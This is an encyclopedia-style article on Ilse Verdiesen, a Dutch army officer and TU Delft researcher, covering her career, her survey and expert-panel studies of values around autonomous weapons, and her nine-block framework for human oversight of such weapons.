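# Ilse Verdiesen: Dutch army officer and researcher on human oversight of autonomous weapons

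## Career in the army and at TU Delft

Ilse Verdiesen is an officer in the Royal Netherlands Army who studies how people can supervise weapons that select and attack targets on their own. She did this research part-time at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) while working for the army, and received her doctorate there in April 2024. In her dissertation, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2024), she observed that lawyers and philosophers have written much of the literature on these weapons. She approached the question as a member of an organisation that might have to use them, so her proposals start from the controls that armed forces already have. She asks where those controls stop working once the weapon is autonomous.

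Being an insider also has drawbacks. The army supported Verdiesen's research, and the Ministry of Defence has an interest in the outcome of the debate, although she describes her research as independent. She worked within the current law of armed conflict because, she says, she is not a legal expert, so she does not ask whether that law is adequate. She also considered only technology that she expected within the next 15 years.

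### Basic terms

Verdiesen takes her definition of an autonomous weapon system from two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and a committee on international law (CAVV). Their most recent joint report on such weapons at the time of her doctorate was *Autonomous weapon systems* (AIV, 2022). Under this definition, a human decides to deploy the weapon, the weapon selects and attacks targets that match preset criteria, and nobody can stop the attack after launch. That last condition makes the definition narrower than some others. *Towards Responsible Autonomy* (Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal, 2019), a paper for the Dutch Ministry of Defence, uses an American definition that also covers weapons an operator can still override. Much of Verdiesen's reasoning depends on this difference, because if nobody can intervene after launch, people can only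 exert influence when they plan the mission or review it afterwards.

Participants in the debate on autonomous weapons usually call for meaningful human control, which requires humans to keep a morally and legally sufficient kind of control over a weapon. *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024) describes it as the requirement that humans, not AI, ultimately remain in control of military operations and morally responsible for them. Scholars credit Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, with making the phrase central to the discussion from 2013 onwards, but they still disagree about exactly what it means. Verdiesen thinks the requirement is insufficient by itself and emphasises human oversight, which is the supervision and review of a weapon's use by people and institutions before, during and after deployment.

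Responsibility and accountability also differ, though writers on these weapons often use the words interchangeably. Responsibility means being answerable for what will happen or what has happened. Accountability concerns only what has happened, and requires people to explain their conduct to a body that can judge it. An officer planning a drone flight is responsible for foreseeing and preventing harm. If the drone hits the wrong people, the officer may have to explain the planning to an investigator or a court. An accountability gap exists where no human can be made to answer for what a weapon did. Many scholars fear that autonomous weapons will create such gaps, and in 2018 a United Nations expert group adopted the principle that humans cannot transfer accountability to machines.

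Verdiesen uses value-sensitive design, a method that brings the study of human values into the design of a technology. The researcher first identifies whom the technology affects and which values it touches (the conceptual investigation), then studies how those people understand and experience the values (the empirical investigation), and finally examines the features of the technology itself (the technical investigation). Her dissertation follows this order, but she did not attempt a full analysis of everyone with a stake in autonomous weapons, and in the technical part she modelled the procedures around a drone flight instead of designing a weapon.

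### Army service and degrees

Verdiesen was born in Rotterdam and joined the Dutch armed forces in 1995, according to her author page at the Dutch military journal *Militaire Spectator*. In the short biography at the back of her dissertation, she wrote that she served in Bosnia in 1996 and in Afghanistan in 2009/2010, but she did not describe her duties there.

The journal's undated page lists her as a major at the Defence Cyber Command, the cyber branch of the Dutch forces, but that rank is out of date. In September 2019, Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal thanked "Lt. Col. Ir. E.P. Verdiesen" for her comments on their paper, so she was a lieutenant colonel by then, more than four years before her doctorate. ("Ir." is the Dutch title for a graduate in engineering.) The latest dated record of her rank, TU Delft's news item *Human oversight necessary for weapon systems with artificial intelligence*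 (4 April 2024), still gives it as lieutenant colonel.

Verdiesen's first master's degree was in Implementation and Change Management at the Open University. Her 2015 thesis examined whether a certain way of organising work can encourage innovative behaviour in a learning organisation. She turned to autonomous weapons during a second master's degree at TU Delft, in Systems Engineering, Policy Analysis and Management, where she specialised in information architecture. Her 2017 thesis, which already used value-sensitive design, studied how people perceive agency in autonomous weapons and which moral values they associate with them. In the same year she published an essay in the magazine *AI Matters* on how humans can remain in control of these weapons, and *Militaire Spectator* carried an article with the same title for military readers.

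Verdiesen spent about six years on her doctorate in the information and communication technology group of TU Delft's Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management. She changed army posts at least once in that time, since she thanks the managers and team members of her last two positions for taking over her work when she was doing research, attending conferences or writing. She also recalls having to rewrite a rejected article completely and being unable to attend conferences in person during the pandemic.

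She publicly defended her dissertation on 3 April 2024. The committee's independent members were C. Jonker of TU Delft, L.M.M. Royakkers of Eindhoven University of Technology, F. Osinga of Leiden University and A. Kaspersen of the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs.

### Supervisors and co-authors

Virginia Dignum and Filippo Santoni de Sio, the supervisors (promotors) of Verdiesen's doctorate, approved the dissertation. Dignum published more with Verdiesen than Santoni de Sio did, co-authoring all seven papers that Verdiesen wrote with others between 2016 and the doctorate. Verdiesen also visited Dignum's research group on responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden every year.

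Santoni de Sio helped mainly with the conceptual part, and Verdiesen thanks him for pressing her, especially at the start, to find the depth in her arguments. He co-wrote two of her articles, a survey of moral values (2019) and the article on accountability and control (2021). In 2018 he and the Delft ethicist Jeroen van den Hoven published one of the best-known philosophical accounts of meaningful human control, but Verdiesen argued in the dissertation she wrote under his supervision that such control is not enough. It is not entirely clear from her wording how far she departs from their account. In the introduction she calls oversight a perspective "complementary to Meaningful Human Control", but in the summary she proposes to focus on oversight "instead of" it.

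Van den Hoven worked with Verdiesen on a different subject, online deliberation, meaning structured debate among large numbers of people. He is scientific director of the Delft Digital Ethics Centre, according to the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank. He wrote a 2016 paper with Verdiesen, Dignum and others on a platform for such debates, and a 2018 article with Verdiesen and Dignum on measuring what participants find morally acceptable. He was neither her promotor nor a member of her doctoral committee. Verdiesen remained interested in deliberation, and in her biography she describes online deliberation systems as a support for democratic decision-making and a way to learn what people value. For her dissertation, she had a panel of experts rank options for using a weapon, discuss the values at stake and rank the options again.

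Verdiesen and Dignum wrote a 2018 workshop paper with Iyad Rahwan on the requirements for a "moral machine" for autonomous weapons. The name refers to the Moral Machine, an online experiment by Rahwan and others in which people judged how driverless cars should act when an accident is unavoidable. Andrea Aler Tubella co-wrote a 2021 article on oversight of military surveillance drones. This article contributed more to the doctorate, because parts of it went into the chapters on the oversight framework and the drone simulation.

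Verdiesen wrote many of her papers with co-authors, but she states at the front of her dissertation that the research is her own and that she conducted it independently. She explains that co-writing articles is common practice in her field, and that using "we" in the text is also customary.

### Public roles

Verdiesen was also a member of the Dutch delegation to the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, where states discuss possible rules for these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group dates from 2017 and has had a Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who described its work to another UN body in his *GGE LAWS Briefing UN Disarmament Commission*. The UN's disarmament office listed Verdiesen as one of ten members of the Dutch delegation for the two sessions of 2019, and gave her role as TU Delft adviser under the Ministry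 of Defence (UNODA, 2019). The delegation also included Merel Ekelhof of VU University Amsterdam, whose work on meaningful human control Verdiesen cites.

In the Netherlands, HCSS carried out a project on military uses of robotic and autonomous systems with money from the Ministry of Defence. The project produced a 2019 paper in which Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal thank Verdiesen for feedback. Their first recommendation was "ethics by design", under which the army would consider ethical questions while a system is being designed and tested, not only when soldiers operate it. This is close to value-sensitive design, but the thanks are no evidence that the idea came from her. The project's final report, *The Military Applicability of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Rademaker, 2021), lists her on a sounding board of 17 people, including three from PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, and one from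 the defence company Thales. She was the only member with two affiliations, again the army and TU Delft.

She spoke on a panel at the 2023 summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs hosted the summit on 15 and 16 February, and Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven were among the organisers of its academic forum, as TU Delft announced in TU Delft's *Research for responsible AI in the military domain*. In her acknowledgements Verdiesen also mentions

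- an expert panel on dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses, at the World Summit AI
- a podcast for the Dutch radio station BNR
- a webinar for EuroISME, a European society for military ethics
- presentations at the AI, Ethics and Society conference, with a first poster in New Orleans in 2018 and a talk on her work in Oxford in 2022.

She names these occasions as high points of her doctoral years and does not go into what she argued at them.

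In the TU Delft news item about her defence, Verdiesen says that a machine should not make decisions about life and death, and that the decision-making process should make clear who is responsible for what a weapon does. The first view does not necessarily rule out autonomous weapons as she defines them, because a human decides to deploy the weapon and its targets have to match criteria set beforehand. A critic who objects to any machine selecting the people it attacks would still find that answer insufficient, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots uses nearly the same sentence about life and death to argue against these weapons.

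Verdiesen was also more confident in the news item than in her dissertation. She told the university's web editors that her structure "assigns responsibility for the actions of the weapon system" by identifying a supervisor. In the dissertation, she wrote that identifying the supervisor means "it might be possible" to attribute responsibility. The dissertation's more cautious wording better reflects her findings, since she had tried out her criteria only in a simulation.

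### Reactions to the doctorate

In the news item, the Ministry of Defence said it expected artificial intelligence to influence all military operations and wanted clear international agreements on the matter. It called the dissertation a valuable contribution to the national and international discussion. TU Delft related the work to European defence, saying that if the Netherlands and Europe intend to defend their own and allied territory, they need universities and companies that can supply the knowledge, including research on responsible oversight of military AI.

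Verdiesen's employer and university made these friendly statements the day after her defence, and neither statement commits them to using what she proposed. More than a year later, Schipper (2025) wrote in *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, a Radboud University master's thesis about the Dutch army, that the practical effectiveness of Verdiesen's framework was still untested in military settings. Verdiesen said she wanted the dissertation to raise awareness and start a discussion within the defence organisation, and thought the approach might also apply to healthcare, cybersecurity or transport.

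### Main publications

- 2016: *MOOD: Massive Open Online Deliberation Platform*
- 2017: *Agency Perception and Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapons* (master's thesis)
- 2017: *How Do We Ensure That We Remain in Control of Our Autonomous Weapons?*
- 2018: *Measuring Moral Acceptability in E-deliberation*
- 2018: *Design Requirements for a Moral Machine for Autonomous Weapons*
- 2019: *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*
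- 2021: *Accountability and Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems*
- 2021: *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*
- 2023: *Value Elicitation on a Scenario of Autonomous Weapon System Deployment* (online in 2022)
- 2024: *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (dissertation)

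## What people value in decisions about autonomous weapons

Value-sensitive design requires evidence about what people value, and in 2017 Verdiesen found hardly any for autonomous weapons. Campaigners said these weapons cross a moral line, but she found no empirical research on the values behind that objection. She tried to gather such evidence over the next five years, first with a survey experiment and later with a panel of experts.

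### The 2017 essay

Verdiesen set out her approach in the essay *How Do We Ensure That We Remain in Control of Our Autonomous Weapons?*, which won a prize in a student contest, according to the magazine AI Matters (2017). There, she uses "control" to mean that a weapon's actions are intentional and follow our plans. Control in this sense depends on design and planning, so people could have it even over a weapon that nobody can stop after launch.

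She imagines a drone that protects a convoy carrying food to a refugee camp and kills four people in an approaching car. She writes that soldiers in the convoy would probably think about their security, and politicians would probably think about responsibility as well. Local residents, who might be related to the dead, would care about accountability and human life. Aid organisations might want an outside investigation, especially if residents said the passengers were just driving by.

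Verdiesen then picks accountability and describes what it would add to the weapon's design, including a screen that shows how the weapon reached its decision, access to its sensor images, and a downloadable record of what its software has learned, which a war tribunal could study. She thinks designers overlook such features unless they consider accountability explicitly, and she calls on governments and industry to do so early.

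She points out that she had not run an experiment, so the reactions of the soldiers and residents are her own guesses. She asked real respondents in her master's thesis, which she finished the same summer.

### A survey of defence staff and civilians

The army posted Verdiesen to Rahwan's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for five months to do this work. In *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, Verdiesen (2017) first looked for values to measure. She got 57 complete responses to an online questionnaire and interviewed six experts, including Peter Asaro of the campaign against killer robots, Miriam Struyk of PAX and two Dutch officers. Each expert chose three photographs and explained what the images stood for. The interviews yielded 22 values, among them predictability and a "right to be killed by a person". Verdiesen eventually chose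 nine items and concedes that she had no objective method for the final choice.

The experiment used a grimmer scenario than the essay. A commander orders a drone to protect a supply convoy near Mosul, Iraq. The drone detects a car approaching at high speed, with four people and large weapon-shaped objects inside, and identifies the driver as a known insurgent. The drone attacks, killing all four people in the car and five children who were playing near the road.

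Each respondent read one of three versions of this story. A human operates the drone in one version, and the drone is autonomous in the other two. One of those two adds that the drone weighs the pros and cons of several options before deciding to attack. The respondents then rated nine statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), one each on blame, trust, harm, human dignity, confidence, expectations, support, fairness and anxiety. The statement for blame was "The drone is to blame for the action", and the one for anxiety was "The actions of the drone worry me".

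Verdiesen emailed the survey to about 40 military colleagues, who passed it on. She received 239 usable responses from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, 149 from military staff and 90 from civilian staff. All but 12 respondents were men. *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2019) added a second sample of 294 civilians from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The paper reports mean scores for four of the nine items. The ranges in the table cover the two autonomous versions.

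| Item | Defence staff: human-operated | Defence staff: autonomous | Online civilians: human-operated | Online civilians: autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | 36 | 24–28 | 29 | 31 |
| Anxiety | 53 | 67–72 | 58 | 66–70 |
| Trust | 41 | 30 | 43 | 40–42 |
| Blame | 23 | 15–18 | 29 | 49–50 |

The defence staff trusted the autonomous drone less, had less confidence in it, supported it less, were more anxious about it and thought it showed less respect for human dignity. Verdiesen found all five differences statistically significant in her thesis, but no significant difference in fairness or expectations. The online civilians were also more anxious about the autonomous drone and less supportive of it, but they rated the two kinds of drone about equally on trust and human dignity. For this sample, the 2019 article gives averages and error bars without significance tests.

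Verdiesen and colleagues conclude that military personnel and civilians share "common ground" on human dignity and anxiety, which could help advance the ethical debate. Their data support this only for anxiety. They write that the dignity effect was "less apparent" among the online civilians, but those respondents gave the autonomous drone a slightly higher dignity score. They also acknowledge that anxiety is an emotion, not a moral value. Both samples showed lower support for autonomous weapons, though the researchers do not count this as common ground.

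The defence staff blamed the human-operated drone a little more than the autonomous one, while the civilians blamed the autonomous drone far more. These answers are hard to interpret because the statement was about the drone even when a human was flying it, so some respondents may have been thinking of the operator. Verdiesen had asked separately about the commander in two earlier pilot studies. In the second, with 709 usable responses, people blamed the commander much less for a bad outcome if the weapon could learn or was sometimes unpredictable. This finding is directly relevant to the fear of an accountability gap, but she dropped the questions about the commander from the final survey because she was unsure how to explain the responses and thought the subject needed more study. The 2019 article therefore has little basis for its claim that the results support concerns about human responsibility.

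Verdiesen's main hypothesis in the thesis was that military personnel would see an autonomous weapon as a mere tool, without mental states. She rejected it because the defence staff attributed more thought, goal-setting and free will to the autonomous drone than to the human-operated one. But the statements she asked them to judge included, for instance, that the drone "decides independently" on its goal. Someone could agree with that because the story calls the drone autonomous, without believing that it has a mind.

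She also argues that the dignity scores contradict Kasher (2016), who held that human dignity depends on the weapon operator's intentions and decisions, not on the type of weapon. But the scores only show that defence staff saw the matter differently, not that they were right.

The defence sample was also split unevenly, with 64 people completing the human-operated version and 96 the plain autonomous one, although the software should have spread them evenly. Verdiesen suspects that some people expected a survey on autonomous weapons and quit when they got a story about an ordinary drone. If so, the groups may have differed from the start. She also used only the story in which children die, because the pilot studies had shown the clearest effects after a bad outcome. People there were much more supportive when the attack killed no bystanders, so the scores in the table may not apply to a successful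 mission.

### The "moral machine" and online debate

Verdiesen wanted a much larger and less Western sample. In the thesis she therefore designed a "moral machine" for autonomous weapons, modelled on Rahwan's driverless-car experiment, which had drawn about 3 million users by May 2017. Users would see two scenarios side by side and choose the more acceptable one. The scenarios could vary in six ways:

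- the weapon (human-operated or autonomous)
- the location (desert or village)
- the kind of bystander (man, woman or child)
- the number of bystanders
- the outcome (with or without collateral damage)
- the mission (defending the convoy or attacking vehicles on a target list).

Each pair would differ in only one of these, so that researchers could tell what had affected users' answers. Users would then see how others had answered and could judge the scenarios again.

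She planned to start with a password-protected version. The driverless-car site let users invent scenarios, and she feared people would use this feature to target particular groups, such as Muslims or women. In *The Design of Human Oversight in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen (2018) still presented the platform as a proposal and said it would have to run for at least a year. The 2018 workshop paper with Dignum and Rahwan added an online survey on how important people found the six variables.

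Such a platform would record only what people accept, however many took part, and Verdiesen had already worked on why that is not enough. In *MOOD* (2016), Verdiesen, Cligge and colleagues described a prototype website for online deliberation that they had built in a ten-week course. They distinguished social acceptance, what people collectively prefer, from moral acceptability, whether the outcome is right. Users proposed a topic, debated it, ranked the options by vote and answered questions about each option's moral effects, such as whether it treats some people differently from others. The team had adapted these questions from an existing questionnaire and had not validated the new wording. They mentioned "killer-robots" as one possible topic.

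In *Measuring Moral Acceptability in E-deliberation* (2018), Verdiesen, Dignum and van den Hoven developed the idea further and adopted political scientist James Fishkin's five conditions for legitimate deliberation. Participants need accurate information, all major positions must be represented, and people should compare positions on the evidence, weigh arguments sincerely and ignore who is making them. Verdiesen later used the same conditions to justify her choice of method for the expert panel.

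### The expert panel

The empirical part of Verdiesen's dissertation consists of this panel and expert interviews. The panel's method came from *Value deliberation* (Pigmans, 2020), a Delft doctoral dissertation that Dignum also supervised. The method is meant to help people with different interests understand one another by discussing values before they argue about solutions.

For *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment* (2022), Verdiesen and Dignum invited 33 experts, and 14 took part in two online sessions. Two filled in the questionnaire at the wrong time, leaving 12 usable results. A third of the participants were researchers, a quarter worked at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, and the others came from policy, industry and, in one case, a non-governmental organisation.

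In the scenario, an armed autonomous aircraft protects soldiers who are clearing a road of improvised bombs. It can recognise faces, weapons and explosives, and it detects movement behind a large rock 300 metres from the soldiers. The experts had to rank six options:

- **A:** The system recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers and warns them, but does nothing else.
- **B:** It recognises the weapons and asks permission to attack.
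- **C:** It recognises the weapons and attacks automatically.
- **D:** It uses facial recognition to identify three armed people as members of an opposing group, with 99% confidence, and attacks automatically.
- **E:** It makes the same identification as in D, shares it with the commander and asks permission to attack.
- **F:** None of the options is acceptable.

The participants received the scenario three days before the session, wrote down an advantage and a disadvantage of each option, and then ranked the options. During the session, they marked which values mattered for each option and whether the option promoted or threatened them. They discussed these values as a group and then ranked the options again. Verdiesen and Dignum combined the individual rankings into a score for each option.

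From most to least acceptable, the order was A, B, E, C, D, F before the discussion and A, B, E, D, C, F after it. Only C and D changed places. In both, the system attacks without asking anyone, but in D it has also identified the people it attacks. The group found the attack with this identification slightly less acceptable than the one without it before the discussion, and slightly more acceptable afterwards.

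The stable part of the ranking is more informative. In both rounds the experts ranked every option in which a human decides to attack, or the system only gives a warning, above C and D, the two options in which the system attacks by itself. Only C and D involve an autonomous attack under the Dutch definition, so none of the panel's three favourites used the weapon autonomously. Anyone who was content with a warning had reason to reject F, so its last place does not mean that the experts accepted autonomous attacks.

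The experts also disagreed about what the 99% figure meant. A computer vision specialist thought 99% was too uncertain, and that the figure made the system harder to understand without improving it. Military participants without that expertise thought it made the system more reliable. Another participant was uncomfortable with the image recognition and raised privacy concerns. Since the 99% identification is what separates D from C, the order of these two options may depend heavily on who takes part. Verdiesen and Dignum similarly advise designers to take participants' backgrounds into account.

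Participants marked eight values as relevant: safety, meaningful human control, proportionality, accountability, responsibility, predictability, reliability and explainability. Human dignity and trust were also on the list they chose from but are not among the eight, although the 2019 article had identified human dignity as one of two points of common ground. The authors base their conclusion that trust is "crucial" mostly on the closing conversation, in which participants said they trusted the warning-only option most.

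### Did the discussion change people's minds?

Verdiesen and Dignum conclude that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options, but a single swap between neighbouring options is too little evidence for that. If two options have close scores, one or two of 12 people can reverse their order. No control group ranked the options twice without a discussion, so the experts might have changed their rankings on a second reading anyway. Verdiesen and Dignum did not use a statistical test because they regarded the data as qualitative.

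When asked, some participants said they had deliberately changed their order, but most said they had not, or had not meant to. The authors suggest that some changed it unconsciously. But careless or inconsistent answers could produce the same change, and the authors could not ask about it during the session because they calculated the results afterwards. Elsewhere in the article they say only that the discussion "could have influenced" the ranking, which is fairer.

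They also invited four outside experts to review the results. Two replied, and both said they could use the results in their own work. Their replies suggest that the findings are useful but do not help establish what caused the swap.

Verdiesen and Dignum defend the small panel by citing information power, the idea that a study needs fewer participants when each has more relevant knowledge. Their question was narrow, they used one scenario, and few people know this field well. This is a reasonable defence of using the panel to collect values and arguments. For instance, participants pointed out that the list lacked distinction, necessity and precaution, which are principles of the law of armed conflict. But the participants' expertise does not make a small change in a ranking less likely to be due to chance.

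The authors admit that non-experts might well have ranked the options differently and chosen other values. This matters because value-sensitive design is also supposed to consider people who never use the technology but are affected by it. Boshuijzen-van Burken, who counts Verdiesen among the key authors applying the method to military systems, argues in a 2023 article for including the values of society at large. The argument draws on the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of armed conflict that refers to the "dictates of public conscience".

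Verdiesen and Dignum also acknowledge two limits of the deliberation. They wrote the options in advance, whereas Pigmans intended participants to formulate them together, so participants could not propose their own. Although the experts learned more about each other's perspectives, Verdiesen and Dignum do not expect the method to achieve its original aim of bringing supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to a mutual understanding. They still see a use for it before the UN talks on these weapons, when online sessions could collect views from people outside the national delegations. Such sessions could include residents of conflict areas, whom Verdiesen had named as stakeholders in her 2017 essay but did not set out to recruit for any of these studies.

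## The framework for human oversight and the gaps it finds

The expert panel marked meaningful human control as one of eight relevant values, but Verdiesen does not think such control is enough to make people accountable for an autonomous weapon. Verdiesen had already argued in a 2019 conference abstract that it "will not suffice". *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum, 2020) proposed a broader approach, the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework. The framework is a grid of nine blocks, each for one means of controlling a weapon before, during or after its deployment. An empty block shows where control is missing.

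### Objections to meaningful human control

In the dissertation, Verdiesen points out that "control" means different things in different fields. Engineers use it for a feedback loop, as when a thermostat compares the room temperature with the setting and adjusts the heating. In studies of how people and technology work together, it is the power to influence what another agent does, for example through rules or sanctions. Scholars of governance look at the institutions that supervise those agents. Armed forces use the word for checking whether an operation is going to plan and changing the plan if it is not.

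Like "control", "oversight" has several meanings, so both terms need careful definition. In the literature Verdiesen reviews, oversight of international institutions can be formal supervision by a higher body or a voluntary arrangement backed by little more than social pressure. She also found that scholars had studied human oversight less than meaningful human control.

She then argues that control, in engineering and in the military, normally means being able to cause or prevent an outcome directly. Nobody can do that after launching an autonomous weapon. That limit follows partly from the narrow Dutch definition she adopted.

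Verdiesen notes that most weapons are "fire-and-forget", with no feedback after launch, so the inability to intervene is not new either. An autonomous weapon differs in that it selects its target after launch, whereas a soldier firing an ordinary missile has usually chosen the target already.

Her remaining objection is that the literature offers no consistent, usable concept of meaningful human control. In an early attempt in 2015, Horowitz and Scharre required that operators make informed, conscious decisions, that they have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that weapons be tested and their users trained. Verdiesen replies that these conditions apply to all weapons, and that this approach focuses on one operator and one machine. Ekelhof's account of attacks by F-16 pilots, which Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023) discusses in *Value Sensitive Design for autonomous weapon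 systems*, supports her second point. The pilot has not collected the intelligence and has to trust that others have checked the target, so the lawfulness of the attack depends on many people.

Later proposals are more concrete. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) want rules that match the type of human control to the weapon and its surroundings. For instance, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting, a human would have to supervise its choice of targets and be able to override it. Umbrello (2021) includes the planning before deployment, where different people control different parts of the decision. Verdiesen concludes that such approaches "disregard the governance layer", meaning the institutions that supervise a weapon's use. That is too harsh, since Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules are about what the law should require and Umbrello looks well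 beyond the operator. But as she describes them, none of these proposals specifies which institution would check that people follow the rules.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's 2018 account is the hardest one for Verdiesen to dismiss. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. A system is under meaningful human control, in their view, if it meets two conditions:

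- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or interacts with the system has a proper technical and moral understanding of it, and its actions can be traced back to that understanding.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack tanks but wants to spare civilians. The drone fails the tracking condition if it attacks in the same way when civilians are next to the tanks. It fails the tracing condition if nobody involved understood both what the drone could recognise and what was morally at stake. Neither condition requires anyone to steer the drone or call it back. Verdiesen accepts this, so her argument about the lost power to intervene is not an objection to the account that sets these conditions.

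Verdiesen replies that this account of meaningful human control leaves out institutions. She relies on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who argues that accountability requires a forum that can question people, judge them and perhaps impose consequences. A commander might understand a drone perfectly, and the drone might respond to all the right reasons, without anyone ever asking the commander to explain an attack. This is Verdiesen's strongest argument, but it only shows that armed forces need oversight as well as the tracking and tracing conditions of meaningful human control.

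Mecacci and Santoni de Sio widened the account in 2019 so that a system could also respond to the reasons of a company, a society or a state. Verdiesen still finds the institutional side missing. Her distinction is valid here, because a weapon can respond to a state's reasons without there being any body that holds people accountable.

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven also concluded that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, quotes their two reasons, that these weapons "cannot track the reasoning required by international law" and that they are not flexible enough to adjust to morally relevant features of their surroundings. If that is right, better institutions could not bring such weapons under meaningful human control, though they could keep them out of use.

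Wood thinks the tracking condition is too strict, because people control a thermostat even though it does not respond to moral reasons. If a colleague who falls ill in the cold visits and the owner forgets to turn up the heating, the owner has neglected a duty but still controls the thermostat. Wood adds that international law does not require weapons to track reasons, because under that law weapons are not expected to make decisions.

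### The nine blocks

Verdiesen took the three layers of her grid from Van den Berg's 2015 model of cyberspace. The technical layer is the weapon itself, the socio-technical layer is the people who work with it, and the governance layer is the institutions that supervise them. She combined the layers with the three phases of deployment and then looked for the instrument that the Dutch armed forces use in each block.

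| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate | Targeting process | Post-mission review |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement | Forward air control | After-action report |
| Technical | Weapon control status | Missile feedback | Battle damage assessment |

Before a mission, the UN or NATO issues a mandate that sets out the mission's tasks but gives no details about the use of weapons. The rules of engagement are more specific about when soldiers may use force. Commanders settle who reports to whom and which area each unit is responsible for. The weapon control status then sets the level of control over a particular weapon.

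During deployment, the targeting process links the aims of the campaign to individual attacks. Its six phases are, in order, the commander's objectives, target selection, the choice of means, the commander's decision, the mission and an assessment of the results. A forward air controller, who directs air attacks, can apply different levels of control to the release of a weapon. In the technical layer, some guided missiles can still use feedback to correct their course.

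Afterwards, a battle damage assessment establishes whether the attack had the intended effect and what other damage it did. The forces file an after-action report each time they use a weapon, and send it through the Military Police to the public prosecutor. The government evaluates the finished mission for parliament and publishes the result, including how many times the forces used weapons. It sometimes orders a second review five years later, but this is not standard.

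The blocks depend on one another. The mandate shapes the rules of engagement, which determine the options for weapon control status. After an attack, information should flow back up, from the damage assessment to the after-action report and then to the post-mission review. The forces can use after-action reports to improve their rules of engagement, but the post-mission review often has no effect on the next mandate. Verdiesen suggests that this is because the UN or NATO writes the mandate while the review is national, and she recommends using the review to inform the next mandate.

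Some instruments fit poorly in their assigned blocks. Verdiesen puts the after-action report in the socio-technical layer, although it is the only instrument in the grid that routinely brings individual uses of weapons before an outside legal authority. She also uses "deployment" in two senses. The columns refer to the deployment of a weapon, but the mandate is issued before the troops leave and the review takes place after the whole mission. Because a mission can include many attacks, an instrument that operates during the mission may have been applied mostly before a particular weapon is in the air.

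### Executive autonomy

Verdiesen uses Castelfranchi and Falcone's distinction between executive and goal autonomy to find out what changes with an autonomous weapon. A system with executive autonomy chooses its means but not its goals, like a drone that picks its own route to coordinates set by an operator. A system with goal autonomy would set its own goals. Verdiesen argues that even a "fully" autonomous weapon has at most executive autonomy, because people decide to deploy it and set its target criteria.

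Most of the Dutch instruments therefore still work. People set the criteria beforehand, within the rules of engagement and the mandate, and the damage assessment, after-action report and mission review remain possible afterwards. Verdiesen considers the existing instruments sufficient to limit the area and duration of an operation and the deployment of weapons. The problems appear in the middle column, where she finds two gaps:

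- In the governance layer, no independent institution oversees the weapon while it is in use.
- In the socio-technical layer, no operator controls the specific actions by which the weapon pursues its goal.

### The missing institution

Verdiesen found nothing in the academic literature to put in the block for governance during deployment. The Dutch forces have a targeting process that fits there, but the military runs it and no independent institution monitors it. Soldiers who break the law may have to answer to a military court, but only afterwards. The targeting process consists largely of decisions that people make before an attack. If nobody can stop a weapon after launch, the process can determine what the weapon will look for, but little of the process is left to carry out before impact.

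Verdiesen writes that both gaps "arise when the concept of autonomy is introduced in weapon systems". This is doubtful for the missing institution. By her own account, no independent body monitors the targeting of conventional weapons either, so autonomy worsens that gap instead of creating it.

She explains that the weakness matters for accountability because the people who later review an attack cannot confirm that it happened as the military describes if nobody independent has monitored the weapon. An outside monitor could therefore provide useful evidence for their review even if it had no power to stop a mistaken attack.

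### The missing operator

The gap in the socio-technical layer depends heavily on definitions. Verdiesen says that executive autonomy by its nature rules out control over the weapon's specific actions. But a drone that chooses its own route could still have an operator who can call it home. The Dutch definition excludes this possibility. For weapons with partial autonomy, Verdiesen leaves open whether operators could supervise and intervene effectively, given the systems' speed and complexity.

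She also defines ongoing control as setting an agent's goals without specifying its actions. By that definition, an operator who could change the weapon's goals in flight would have ongoing control even if the weapon chose every manoeuvre itself. The important loss is that people can no longer change the goals or cancel the attack.

Verdiesen relates the two gaps to three ways people may fail to account for a weapon's actions. The technology may be so closed that nobody can retrieve information about its decisions. The operators may lack the skill, knowledge or motivation to interpret what it did. Or no institution may press them to explain. The missing institution fits the third of these well, but the missing operator fits the list less well, because someone who cannot intervene in an attack may still be able to understand it and explain it afterwards.

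Filling both blocks would not fully settle the debate about accountability gaps either. Verdiesen observes that many scholars who use the phrase are really concerned with blame. Crootof, for example, fears that an autonomous weapon's actions could seriously violate the law of war without anyone being criminally liable. A forum that hears an officer's explanation does not solve that problem if the officer has committed no crime.

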